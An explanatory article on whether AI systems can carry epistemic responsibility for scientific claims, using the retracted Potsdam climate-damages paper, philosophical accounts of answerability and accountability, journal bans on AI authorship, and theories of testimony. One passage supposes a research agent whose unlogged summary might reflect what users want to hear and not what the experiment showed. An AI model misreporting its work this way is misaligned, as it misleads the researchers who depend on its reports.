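# Can AI Systems Carry Epistemic Responsibility in Science?

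## What does it mean to be responsible for a scientific claim?

Someone has epistemic responsibility for a scientific claim if others may rightly ask them to justify it, correct its errors and make amends for them. Researchers take on this responsibility when they put their names on a paper. Much of science's ability to correct itself depends on those names, because a reader who doubts a result knows whom to ask, and the person asked has to defend the work, fix it or withdraw it. AI systems now write papers, prove theorems and draft reviews, so people in science have to decide whether these systems can take on such duties or only help the people who have them.

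Being responsible for a scientific claim can mean carrying out the duties that come with it, or being bound by those duties, as someone others can hold to them. A spreadsheet macro that flags impossible figures carries out part of an author's duty, but nobody thinks the macro is bound by it. In people the two nearly always go together, so it helps to begin with a case that involves only people.

### A mistake about Uzbekistan

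On 17 April 2024 *Nature* published "The economic commitment of climate change" by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany. They estimated that climate change would cost the world $38 trillion a year by 2049. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that tracks withdrawn papers, counted 168 citations and more than 300,000 views. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes long-term scenarios for banks and others. It used the paper's damage function, the formula that turns changes in climate into lost output, in those scenarios (NGFS, 2025).

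Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, then reran the analysis, leaving out one country at a time. Leaving out almost any other country barely changed the projections, but without Uzbekistan the projected loss of world output in 2100 fell from 62% to 23%, and the loss by 2050 from 19% to 6%, according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*. In the dataset, Uzbekistan's economy shrank by almost 90% in 2000. The World Bank's figures for the country over the past 40 years range from a 0.2% loss to 7.7% growth. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traced the false crash to a currency conversion error. The figures for 1995 to 1999 used market exchange rates instead of rates adjusted for local prices, and the figures from 2000 on came from another source.

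A second critique came from Christof Schötz, who also works at PIK. In *Matters Arising*, the journal's format for published criticism of its papers, Schötz (2025) argued that Kotz and colleagues had underestimated their uncertainty. Regional economies rise and fall together, so a thousand regions provide fewer than a thousand independent observations. Once the analysis properly accounted for this, the results were no longer statistically significant.

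The authors accepted most of this. They repaired the Uzbek data, changed the statistical model and estimated a loss of 17% by mid-century, with a likely range of 6 to 31%, compared with 11 to 29% in the original. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and all three authors agreed to a retraction, which appeared on 3 December 2025. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the authors and the institute "take full responsibility for the original oversight" and thank their four critics by name. The central banks' network warned its users the same day and said it was not liable for anyone's reliance on its scenarios.

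Hsiang objected that the authors had changed their method along with the data, and called this "antithetical to the scientific method". Schötz told Retraction Watch that the correction still missed correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors replied that these correlations fade with distance.

### Attributable, answerable, accountable

In one sense, an exchange rate was responsible for the 19%. The philosopher Robert Pennock (American Scientist, 2024) distinguishes this causal sense from the one that matters for authorship. After a car crash, investigators may find that brake failure was "responsible", meaning that it caused the crash. Whether the mechanic was responsible is a different question, and the answer may bring blame. On Pennock's account, people bear responsibility for the mistakes that tools cause. The critics went to the three people who had signed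 the paper, and it hardly mattered who had made the Uzbek conversion.

This second kind of responsibility is always responsibility to someone. *Holding others responsible* builds on the philosopher Gary Watson's remark that a person or group is responsible to others for something. For a scientific claim, those others are the colleagues who build on it, the editors who published it, and outsiders such as the central banks.

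Philosophers disagree about how many kinds of responsibility there are. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Shoemaker, 2011) distinguishes three. An action or attitude is attributable to someone when it expresses what they care about or stand for, and so reflects on their character. Similarly, a scientific claim is attributable to an author who has actually committed to it, so that any care or carelessness in it is the author's own.

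Answerability is being open to demands for reasons for what one claimed or did. In a review of David Shoemaker's book *Responsibility from the Margins*, Talbert (2016) explains that the typical question is why you did this instead of that, which makes sense only for an agent who could see reasons on both sides. For example, if asked why the revised Potsdam analysis allowed for correlation only within 500 kilometres, its authors could say what they had considered and why they stopped there.

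To be accountable is to be open to blame, sanction or loss of standing. Shoemaker ties accountability to the demands that define a relationship, and the sanctions he describes range from an angry word to public shaming. A retraction notice falls somewhere in that range, whatever its purpose.

Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects the threefold scheme. She argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that accountability is answerability in cases where the person has broken an obligation to others. Shoemaker contrasts a husband who every anniversary buys his wife flowers she dislikes with one who has affairs. The wife is disappointed in the first and furious with the second. Smith replies that both husbands are responsible in the same way, and that the reactions differ because the second husband's conduct is worse.

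If Smith is right, anyone from whom others can properly demand a justification is also open to blame when the justification fails. If Shoemaker is right, it could make sense to question a contributor whom it would make no sense to blame. Shoemaker thinks some human beings are in roughly that position, because people who can weigh reasons but have an impaired capacity for empathy may be answerable without being accountable. Even on Smith's view, it is useful to have both "answerable" and "accountable", since asking people for reasons is different from penalizing them.

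Smith also gives a test for distinguishing answering for something from explaining it. "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for causes, because a person's height doesn't depend on their judgment of reasons. The same is true of asking why a thermometer reads two degrees high. The error can be explained fully and correctly without anyone answering for it.

Responsibility is also distinct from reliability. A good thermometer is reliable but not responsible for anything, while the Potsdam authors were responsible for a number that was badly wrong. Philosophers of testimony disagree about whether reliability alone could ever justify taking a person's word, or a machine's.

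### Five duties

In practice, responsibility for a scientific claim consists of five duties: vouching for the claim, correcting or retracting it, declaring interests, reviewing others' work, and bearing the consequences of failure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes prospective responsibility, which comes with a role, from retrospective responsibility, which involves judging someone for what they did. The first four duties are prospective and the last is retrospective.

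Pennock compares signing a paper to endorsing a check. A researcher has a duty to vouch for the claim by reviewing the protocols, data, calculations and results, and then declaring that the evidence supports it. In the Potsdam case, plotting each country's figures or dropping each country in turn would have been enough. A program could do that and report that it had, but a signature also binds the signer, because other people can hold that person responsible if the claim fails and will trust their next signature less. Journals use authorship rules to try to specify who must sign on these terms.

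Correcting a claim requires the ability to notice an error, or recognise one that someone else points out, then work out what else depends on it and publish the repair. The Potsdam researchers did this publicly. *Data and code for "The economic commitment of climate change"* (2025) contains the repaired files and Kotz's email address for questions. The researchers were answerable because critics could demand a reply and editors could act without their consent. It also mattered that when the first critique appeared, almost 16 months after the paper, they still remembered the work, had access to the data and had careers that the outcome could affect.

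Declaring an interest means recognizing what might bias one's judgment and disclosing it. PIK paid for most of the research time behind the Potsdam paper, outside funders paid for part of Kotz's position, and the paper's page in *Nature* lists the outside funding. A program with access to the grant records could compile such a list. But the duty to disclose applies only to a party that has something to gain or owes somebody loyalty, and that does wrong by hiding it.

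One of *Nature*'s anonymous referees only partly fulfilled the fourth duty in this case. The referee found the manuscript "fairly convincing" but had "a hard time in believing the results", which seemed too large, and approved the paper after some exchanges with the authors. The suspicion was sound, and fulfilling the duty would have meant checking it against the data. Referees also have weaker obligations than authors. They owe the editor an honest and competent judgment, but *Nature* published this referee's comments anonymously, so only the editor can go back and ask about them.

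The fifth duty involves little to carry out, so the distinction between carrying it out and being bound by it mostly disappears. A program can write an apology, but it can't lose standing unless it has some. For researchers, this loss is measurable. Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger found in *The Career Effects of Scandal* (2017) that after a retraction, citations to a scientist's earlier, sound papers fall by about 10%.

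### Corrections, expressions of concern and retractions

Journals have three ways of marking a published paper as faulty, and most look to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for editors and publishers, for guidance on which to use. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* compares the criteria. A correction is for a small error that leaves the conclusions intact. A retraction is a public notice that readers should no longer rely on the work, and it requires clear evidence of unreliable findings or serious misconduct. An expression of concern is an interim notice for when doubts are credible but the evidence is incomplete.

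In July 2024 *Nature* corrected the Potsdam paper because some rows of data appeared as decimals instead of percentage points, and it retracted the paper 17 months later. A drought paper led from Oxford estimated that the atmosphere's growing demand for water made droughts about 40% more severe. The researchers then discovered that their code had misread dates when it selected the data. *Nature* issued an expression of concern in May 2026 and a retraction in September, according to Retraction Watch's *Oxford researchers retract Nature paper on 'atmospheric thirst' for calculation errors*. The referees had raised several questions about the manuscript, but none about the errors that led to the retraction.

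The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Corrections and Version Control* reserves corrections for errors of fact that the authors should have recognised at the time, and leaves matters of debate to letters and new papers. By that standard, the Uzbek figures were plainly an error, while Schötz's remaining objection about distant regions looks more like a debate about method.

According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's revised guidance of August 2025 means editors should now retract a paper when they cannot verify its authorship, have serious concerns about accountability for the research, or find undisclosed involvement of AI. So a paper can be retracted because nobody credible answers for it, even if no one has found a false statement in it.

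### Why such duties should make science self-correcting

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account in a 1942 essay, which named four norms of science: judge claims by impersonal criteria whoever makes them, treat findings as common property, put the work before private gain, and subject everything to organized scepticism. He thought fraud was rare because scientists answer to fellow experts who can check their claims, and he did not assume that scientists were more honest than other people.

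In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), the philosopher Helen Longino argues that a community produces knowledge only if it has places for criticism, publicly recognised standards and a fair distribution of intellectual authority, and if its beliefs change over time in response to criticism. She calls this last condition uptake. If *Nature* had printed the two critiques and left the paper standing, it would have tolerated criticism without uptake.

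David Hull, a philosopher of biology, explained in *Science as a Process* (1988) why researchers check each other's work. They want credit, mainly the kind they get when others use their results. To produce those results they must use other people's, and a bad one can ruin months of work. Hull thought this was why scientists punish fabrication more harshly than theft of ideas, since theft harms one colleague while fabrication harms everyone who relies on the finding. People check results that they need or that threaten their own position. Hsiang's group works on the economic damage from climate change, so they had reason to check the Potsdam estimate closely.

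These accounts differ in what they require of an individual contributor. Merton's and Hull's depend on people who have something to gain and lose. Longino's uptake is a property of a community, which can drop a claim even if its author has died or never replies. A contributor who cannot be bound by anything may therefore be able to work within a self-correcting science, provided that enough of the others can be.

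People disagree about how well this system works even among humans. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* treats the Potsdam episode as an example of good science at work. Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, complains that *Nature* retracted the paper more than 18 months after first learning of its flaws, and an American Enterprise Institute article reports that a critic named Hopper had sent his objections to the lead author and the editors. Roger Pielke is a long-standing critic of how climate research reaches policy. His dates can be disputed, but the paper stood for nearly 20 months, long enough for the central banks to build on it.

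That paper was famous and had motivated critics. Hull's reasoning suggests that a result nobody needs may never be checked. Retraction Watch's *Journal's investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026) describes a 2019 article in a leading economics journal that stood until 2026, when an investigation found modern lettering in images supposedly from the middle of the 20th century. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that the journal *Bioengineered* retracted 119 papers in October 2026 amid suspicions about paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers to people who want publications. Work that looks sound can also fail when repeated. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies in 2015, 97% of the originals had reported a statistically significant result, but 36% of the repetitions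 did. People will measure AI systems against human responsibility, which itself lets some unreliable results through.

### AI systems and the people behind them

Scientists already use AI to search the literature, analyse large datasets and automate routine experiments (Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor, 2026, *Responsible AI for Research*). Much of this is the kind of help a statistics package gives. An AI contributor is an AI system whose work on a paper, proof or review would earn a person credit. If an AI system had assembled the Potsdam dataset, it would have been an AI contributor. A research agent carries out many steps of a study by itself, such as planning the analysis, running the code and writing up the result.

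The operator of an AI system is the person or group who sets it to work on a task, and the developer is the company or laboratory that built the underlying model. A guarantor is a named person who answers for an entire piece of work, regardless of who or what did each part.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts produced by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. Less than 24 hours later, it withdrew three of them because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the AI contributor, so there was little doubt about whom to ask about the errors. Often these roles are divided among different parties. A university group may run an agent built by a company on another continent, and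 the person who signs the paper may have read only the final output.

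## Why do journals refuse to list AI systems as authors?

The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has listed a computer as an author for more than thirty years. He calls it Shalosh B. Ekhad, Hebrew for "three B one", after an AT&T 3B1 he used. In 1990 a combinatorics journal published a two-page proof of Dixon's theorem, an identity about binomial coefficients, with Ekhad as the sole author. Zeilberger wanted computers to get credit for the proofs they find. The byline did no harm, since readers could check the proof and anyone with a question knew to write to Zeilberger.

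Most journals had no rule about AI authors until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and several papers named it as a co-author. Boris Steipe discussed the dispute in the newsletter Sentient Syllabus in January 2023. Steipe also cites a 2022 paper that lists GPT-3, an earlier language model, as first author. Two researchers had the model write about itself.

On 26 January 2023 Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, replied with an editorial titled "ChatGPT is fun, but not an author". *Science* banned all AI-generated text and treated violations as scientific misconduct. By contrast, Ryan Jenkins and Patrick Lin held that an AI system can be an author if it contributes enough. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* describes the compromise that emerged, in which researchers may use AI to prepare manuscripts if they disclose it. Hosseini and colleagues (2025)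 recount in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* that guidelines soon ended AI bylines.

Bans on AI authorship are now close to universal in some fields. *Artificial intelligence in oncology publishing* found that 58 of 60 leading cancer journals had one, and the other two had posted no explicit rule. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* found that 29 of 32 orthopaedic and general medical journals had an AI policy, and 22 of those explicitly barred AI authors. In a different sample of journals in October 2023, 24% had an AI policy of any kind.

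### What the rules require

The most influential definition of an author comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations thousands of medical journals follow. An author must meet all four of its criteria:

1. contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data;
2. draft the paper, or review it critically for important intellectual content;
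3. approve the final version;
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means ensuring that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Authors should also know which co-authors are responsible for which other parts, and have confidence in the integrity of those parts.

An AI system can already design a study and draft the paper. Approving the paper and agreeing to be accountable for it are harder, because they commit the author to respond if a reader later finds a problem. Steipe asked ChatGPT whether it would co-author a paper, and it refused. Steipe then asked it for a table of contributors, with a column for whether each agreed to be a co-author, and ChatGPT filled in "I do" for itself. Because its answer changed with the format of the question, its consent doesn't mean much. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue in *Authorship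 responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that only an autonomous moral agent, choosing in light of its own values, can validly consent to publication.

In January 2026 the ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells authors not to list or cite AI as an author, and makes humans responsible for checking whatever AI helped to produce, citing the right sources and ruling out plagiarism. Its stated reason is that AI can produce authoritative-sounding output that is wrong, incomplete or biased. This is a good reason to check the output but a weak reason to refuse authorship, since human authors also make authoritative-sounding errors.

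COPE, the publication-ethics body, gives a reason that fits the rule better. It says AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work", in a statement that one journal reproduces in its *Generative AI Policy*. COPE adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements.

Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, has dropped the word "currently" from its rule against AI authorship. The older rule, which UC Merced Library's *Nature Statement on Authorship and AI* preserves, was that language models "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria", because nobody can effectively hold them accountable. Springer's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page still had that sentence in July 2025. The publisher announced updated policies on 10 September 2026, and its *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*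 now reads "AI is a tool and cannot be held accountable", so only a human can be an author. The change may just be tidier drafting, but the rule no longer reads as a judgment about one generation of models. In a summary of its *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), the publisher forbids assigning authorship to AI in the same list as fabricating data.

The preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, have a more practical version of the rule. openRxiv's *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) requires every author to be a verifiable human, affiliated with an organisation that the servers can ask to investigate if someone alleges fraud.

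Other journals have concentrated on what human authors must disclose. Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines* (2026), a summary of the rules as of April, reports that the publisher PLOS requires authors to name the AI tools they used, explain how they validated the output and specify which parts of the article it affected. Authors must also ensure that interpretive statements reflect their own ideas. On 2 December 2026, Daniel Routledge and the staff editors of *PLOS Medicine* set out further updates in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*. They wrote that authors, reviewers and readers need more clarity about AI use and disclosure because researchers increasingly use AI in studies, manuscripts and peer review.

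The condition about authors' own ideas is stricter than it looks. Suppose a researcher reads an AI system's interpretation of some data, tests it thoroughly and comes to believe it. By the standard Pennock sets in *American Scientist*, where endorsing a report matters more than composing it, the researcher has done enough, but it is less clear whether the interpretation is the researcher's "own idea".

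The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science (BJPS) is much stricter. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (2026), published on 7 October, bars AI from authorship and makes human authors responsible for everything in the manuscript. They must declare any use of AI in conceiving, researching or writing the paper, and for anything more complex than translation they must give the tool, the dates and the exact prompts. The journal may retract a paper if its authors hide such use. It strongly discourages authors from using AI to generate arguments, proofs, examples or summaries of other people's work, or even to improve the prose. The more an author does so, the more likely the editors are to reject the paper without review. They are more relaxed about the use of AI for preliminary reading lists and code for formal models.

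The BJPS editors say that philosophers have reached no consensus on AI and that its capacities are changing fast, so they would rather be too restrictive than too permissive. They also see philosophy as a discipline conducted "by persons, for persons", which aims to cultivate understanding and not merely to generate truths. This last reason doesn't depend on accountability, because it would also count against an AI author that could answer every question about its paper and lose its reputation for getting things wrong.

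In *AI and authorship*, Branas and Levine (2026) likewise want human authors for more than accountability. They argue that science corrects itself because many people work independently, and that researchers who rely on similar systems trained on similar data will make mistakes that are more alike. They therefore want the research question and the final judgment of the evidence to come from humans. Their rule is hard to apply, though, because it lets AI help with "hypothesis generation" but not with "idea generation", and it is hard to see how an author would tell these apart.

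### Must every author be able to take responsibility?

The usual argument for the ban is that an author must be able to take responsibility for the paper, and an AI system cannot take responsibility for anything.

Resnik and colleagues argue that AI systems can't be responsible because they lack moral agency, the capacity to act on moral choices. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, argue that ChatGPT cannot assert or promise anything. The argument against AI authorship fails if an AI system could meet the conditions for responsibility, which is a large question of its own. It also fails if authors don't need to be responsible, and the philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, thinks that in practice they don't.

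Levy grants that AI systems cannot answer for a paper, but he replies that many human authors cannot either, including some who publish in ICMJE member journals. A data analyst may barely understand the hypothesis the data are meant to test. An investigator at one site of a large clinical trial may be indispensable there and have nothing useful to add about the rest. Often not even the lead author can both understand the whole contribution and verify each part of it. Some fields also rely on models that many people have modified over the years, and nobody can now reconstruct all the changes. Collaboration has gone furthest in physics, where a 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson listed more than 5,000 authors.

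Perhaps the ICMJE's accountability criterion requires only that authors can get a problem investigated, even if they can't personally vouch for every part. Levy rejects this reading as too weak, because a research coordinator who took no part in the study could meet that requirement. This objection seems hasty, because authors must meet all four ICMJE criteria and the coordinator would still fail the requirement to contribute. The weaker reading also fits the Potsdam authors, who missed the Uzbek error but had to trace and repair it once critics found it.

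An AI system might well be able to trace such an error, but it is unclear whether it can commit in advance to doing so. A chatbot that helped with a paper in 2024 may no longer be available in 2026, and if it is, it may have no record of the work. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each research agent a tracking number, so that others could find every paper it worked on and look for recurring errors. They compare this to the serial number on an electron microscope, but admit that it is unclear when an updated agent is still the same agent.

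Levy sees three ways out:

- *Drop accountability as a criterion.* Journals would then grant authorship for a substantial intellectual contribution, and they might have to admit that some AI systems already qualify.
- *Enforce the ICMJE criteria as written.* This would exclude AI systems along with many people who now count as authors. They could get a lesser status, which Levy calls "authorship-lite", but many large collaborations would have no full author at all.
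- *Make accountability local.* Each author would answer only for their own contribution.

Levy considers local accountability the least disruptive of his three options, but it still excludes AI systems, because they cannot take responsibility even for their own part of the work. So despite the title of his paper, the ban on AI authors survives under two of the three. He has refuted the idea that every author is responsible for the whole paper.

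Resnik and colleagues reply that someone must be responsible when data turn out to be irreproducible or an image looks fabricated, and that public health can be at stake. That is true, but it shows only that every paper needs at least one responsible author, and a paper by a human guarantor and an AI co-author would have one. Steipe proposed something like this in 2023. The human authors would decide by consensus whether to list the AI, rate its contribution on a scale from "negligible" to "essential", and take full responsibility themselves.

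The best objection to this proposal is that readers who see three names on a paper, one of them a language model's, will think more people stand behind the result than really do. Tang's (2024) term "false accountability", from *Artificial intelligence authorship*, fits this case well. The human authors might be misled too. Resnik and colleagues note that people in complex organisations tend to shift responsibility onto someone or something else, and a co-author that can never object would make that very easy. Ekhad's bylines avoided the problem because mathematicians knew whose computer Ekhad was.

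Since 1996 Pennock has argued that papers should replace the list of authors with something like film credits, which state what each person did. Many journals now use a version of this, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy. Pennock would list AI systems as equipment, much as a film's credits mention Panavision cameras. Readers would learn what the AI did and could judge how far to trust those parts of the work, without anyone implying that the AI will respond to their questions. Detailed credits remove much of the reason for wanting an AI byline. They also fit Levy's local accountability, since each person's entry shows which part they answer for.

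### Dead authors

Steipe raises other human cases that seem to break the rule. Some authors must remain anonymous for their own safety, some write as members of a consortium, and some are dead when their paper appears. Papers co-authored by the mathematician Paul Erdős kept appearing for years after he died in 1996. A dead author can't approve the final version, answer a critic or sign a correction. If journals allow that, an inability to respond can't be what disqualifies an AI system.

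But a dead author once took responsibility for the work, or at least for an earlier version of it, and could have answered questions about it then. The surviving co-authors can say what the person thought and why. If the work turns out to be fraudulent, the dead author's reputation suffers, though the person can no longer be harmed. Journals make an exception for dead authors because they once satisfied the rule and the living take over their duties. An anonymous author is easier to accommodate, because an editor may still know who it is.

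This defence would not cover someone whose name went onto a paper they had never seen in any form, and such a byline does look improper, whether the person is alive or dead. The defence also works only if the rule concerns authors' relationship with their community, not their abilities at the moment of publication. If a journal barred AI systems simply because they can't reply to email, it would have to bar dead authors as well.

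### Would the rule change if AI systems did?

Steipe complained in 2023 that journals were ruling out AI authors by definition. He asked what they would do if a later language model could meet the accountability requirement, and suggested that anyone who would still refuse to list it is rationalizing an intuition.

Resnik and colleagues support the ban for now, but they don't object to AI authors in principle. They say they are open to AI systems becoming moral agents but think journals should treat AI systems as they are now, just as an eight-year-old can't vote yet even though she will be an adult in ten years. The BJPS editors and Branas and Levine would have reason to keep the ban even if AI systems became moral agents, the editors because of their view of philosophy, and Branas and Levine because they demand that questions come from humans.

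Giving AI systems legal status would matter less than COPE's remark about legal entities suggests. Resnik and colleagues point out that American law has treated corporations as legal persons for over 130 years without recognising them as inventors. They also argue that legal status wouldn't make AI systems morally responsible.

Copyright law raises a similar question. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image with an AI system as its sole author, and in 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal. In *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, Moruzzi (2026) argues that copyright law's requirement of a human author is a proxy for certain capacities, such as acting on intentions and controlling the result. On that reading, the law does not exclude other species or machines simply because they aren't human. Moruzzi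 also cites the philosopher Michel Foucault's claim that texts acquired real authors, as opposed to mythical or religious ones, when authorities wanted someone to punish for them. If Foucault is right, the link between authorship and liability is older than scientific journals.

### Credit and blame

Authorship combines credit for a piece of work with responsibility for it. For most of the history of science this caused little trouble, because the people who did the work were also to blame if it was bad. Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, argue that AI separates the two. Credit for a good result depends on a person's skill and effort, and someone who has a language model do most of the work has put in less. Blame for a bad result requires only that the person released it carelessly or recklessly. Users of AI may therefore deserve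 full blame for its failures but much less credit for its successes.

Suppose an AI system had built the Potsdam dataset, run the analysis and written the paper, and three people had read it and signed. If the estimate had been right, colleagues might reasonably have given the three little credit for the discovery. When it turned out to be wrong, they would have deserved at least as much criticism as the real authors received, despite having done less of the work, because they hadn't checked the figures for Uzbekistan or anywhere else.

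Resnik and colleagues note that principal investigators don't usually bear full responsibility for misconduct by their students, because a student can share the blame. They argue that today's AI systems cannot be at fault, so the fault must lie with the people who used them or with no one. They think that publishing AI-conducted research without reviewing it is reckless, and US federal rules allow a finding of research misconduct for recklessness even without intent. They concede that nobody has yet brought such a case over a research agent's behaviour, and that institutions would need guidance on how to tell negligence from recklessness.

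The asymmetry also means that, on a strict reading, the ICMJE rules can leave a paper with no eligible author. Resnik and colleagues imagine a scientist who gives an AI research agent a project, hears two weeks later that it has finished, makes some revisions and tells it to submit the paper. The scientist can agree to be accountable but may not have contributed enough to count as an author, and the agent, which did contribute enough, cannot be accountable.

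Their solution is for the human to contribute more, preferably from the start. If it is too late for that, the scientist could audit the data, reproduce an experiment or propose another interpretation. Some of this would improve the paper, and a guarantor ought to do an audit anyway. But it is odd for a journal to reward work that someone adds to qualify as an author. If the agent's study is sound and a competent person has checked it, the extra contribution may make the byline legitimate without helping readers.

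Editors may not be able to enforce such a requirement. In BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), a long-serving editor of the journal *Bioethics* describes authors who submit two or three full-length manuscripts a week on unrelated topics. Some acknowledge that AI drafted the manuscripts, some acknowledge only part of its role, and some don't acknowledge it at all. Since editors can't reliably tell who or what wrote a text, one proposal is that they should stop asking and care only about who is responsible for it.

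Resnik and colleagues answer that authorship rules have always been hard to enforce. Editors could never reliably detect ghostwriters or honorary authors, who lend their names without doing the work, but both practices were still wrong. The comparison holds for credit, since a person who claims to have written what a machine wrote is claiming too much. It holds less well for responsibility. If the person has checked everything and will answer for all of it, readers know whom to ask and are mistaken only about how much of the work that person did. *Owning what one did not make* (2026) usefully distinguishes an unsupported claim to be the sole creator of a work from a supported claim to have edited it. A person who edited a machine's text could make either claim about the same work, but only the second would be true.

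## Can scientists take an AI system's word as they take a colleague's?

Scientists learn most of what they know about their own subject by being told it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) wrote that he believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, though he had evidence for neither. Because he had struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus, he doubted that he could ever follow the evidence for relativity. Yet it would be strange to call these beliefs irrational.

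Hardwig's explanation is that there can be good reasons for believing something that aren't evidence for it. A cancer researcher has evidence that smoking causes cancer. A layperson has good reasons to think the researcher has that evidence, because the researcher has spent years on the question. These reasons are about the researcher, not cancer, and the case against smoking gets no stronger when one more person hears that somebody has studied it. So a chain of people who take each other's word must end with someone who has the evidence.

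Scientists are often laypeople within their own fields. Hardwig's example is a physics paper from the early 1980s, whose 99 authors measured how often a beam of high-energy light produced charmed particles. They spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and another 50 collecting data, and five groups then went through more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig that many of the others would not know how the team had reached a given number in the paper. Nobody could have done the experiment alone, and the result would have been obsolete long before anyone who tried had finished. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the group as a whole knows them. Either way, the knowledge depends on the honesty and care of people whose work their colleagues haven't checked. He thinks fraud horrifies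 scientists because it reminds them how much of their own work rests on results they could not verify.

### Trust and reliance

Scientists depend on thermometers as well as on colleagues. Philosophers usually distinguish trusting people from relying on things as Annette Baier did in 1986, by saying that misplaced trust can end in betrayal and not just disappointment. Relying on a thermometer means only expecting it to work, while trusting a colleague means expecting her to honour a commitment, for example to have run the experiment she says she ran.

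Some philosophers use "trust" more loosely. Inkeri Koskinen's *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2023) mentions two such accounts. For Philip Nickel, trusting something means believing that it is worth relying on and that one is entitled to rely on it. For C. Thi Nguyen, it means not questioning the thing, as when a climber trusts a rope. People can trust machines in either sense, but the dispute about AI in science concerns the stronger sense, in which the one who is trusted could do wrong by letting others down.

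Edouard Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, denies that scientists need to trust each other. He distinguishes trust from reliance differently from Baier. For him, trusting a colleague's report means assuming that she has good reasons for it, while relying on her means assuming only that she is able to get it right and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on hitters in this sense. Even Ty Cobb, one of the best hitters ever, had a career average of .366, so a manager who assumed that a hitter would get a hit would usually be wrong, but he still has to pick a team. Similarly, a lost hiker may follow directions from a stranger who isn't sure of them, and then ask the next person.

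Machery discusses a senior scientist who learned that a postdoctoral researcher had been inventing exciting data. She had stopped looking at his original data because she wanted the results to be true. Machery advises her to choose collaborators by genuine signs of competence and good intentions, which she can do without trusting anyone.

If Machery is right, scientists need not exclude an AI system just because it is unfit for trust in Baier's sense. But the kind of reliance he describes still requires some reason to think that the source is trying to get things right. For a colleague, one such reason is that a false report would damage her career. For an AI system, scientists would need evidence that its reports depend on what happened in the experiment and not on what the user seems to want to hear.

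### One sentence from three sources

Suppose a team finds that a compound slows the growth of cells in a dish. The finding means little if the solvent that carries the compound also slows growth, so the team needs a control experiment in which the cells get the solvent alone. The result could reach them in three ways:

- A colleague who ran the control says, "The control experiment showed no effect."
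- A plate reader, an instrument that estimates growth from the light passing through each sample, prints the same figures for cells with and without the solvent.
- A research agent that planned the study, directed the laboratory's robots and analysed the data writes in its summary, "The control experiment showed no effect." Nobody logged the run, so the team has neither the agent's commands nor its raw measurements.

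Whether the team should believe the result depends on why testimony is ever a good reason to believe anything. Testimony means telling others something so that they may believe it on the teller's word.

Reductionists treat testimony like any other evidence. They think the listener needs independent grounds for believing the source is reliable, and infers from those grounds that the statement is probably true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists some standard objections, including that people have checked too little testimony to support such an inference, and that young children learn from what others tell them without reasoning this way. These objections matter less in a laboratory, where people do keep track of who and what has been reliable.

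A reductionist needs evidence of reliability before trusting the colleague, the plate reader or the agent. The team may know that others have successfully repeated the colleague's earlier controls, and it may have calibrated the plate reader against samples with known values. For the agent, it would need to know how often such summaries have turned out to be true in similar experiments. Without a log, the team can't check this control, and if teams generally don't keep logs, nobody will collect the track record that could justify believing the next summary.

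Jennifer Lackey's theory, set out in *Learning from Words* (2008), is the most favorable to AI. She holds that whether we can learn from a statement depends on its reliability, whatever the speaker believes. Her example is a creationist schoolteacher who feels bound to teach evolution accurately. The pupils come to know that humans evolved, although their teacher doesn't believe it. On this view, an AI system's lack of beliefs, if it does lack them, is no obstacle to learning from it. Lackey also expects listeners to have some positive reason for accepting what they hear, though a much weaker one than reductionists demand.

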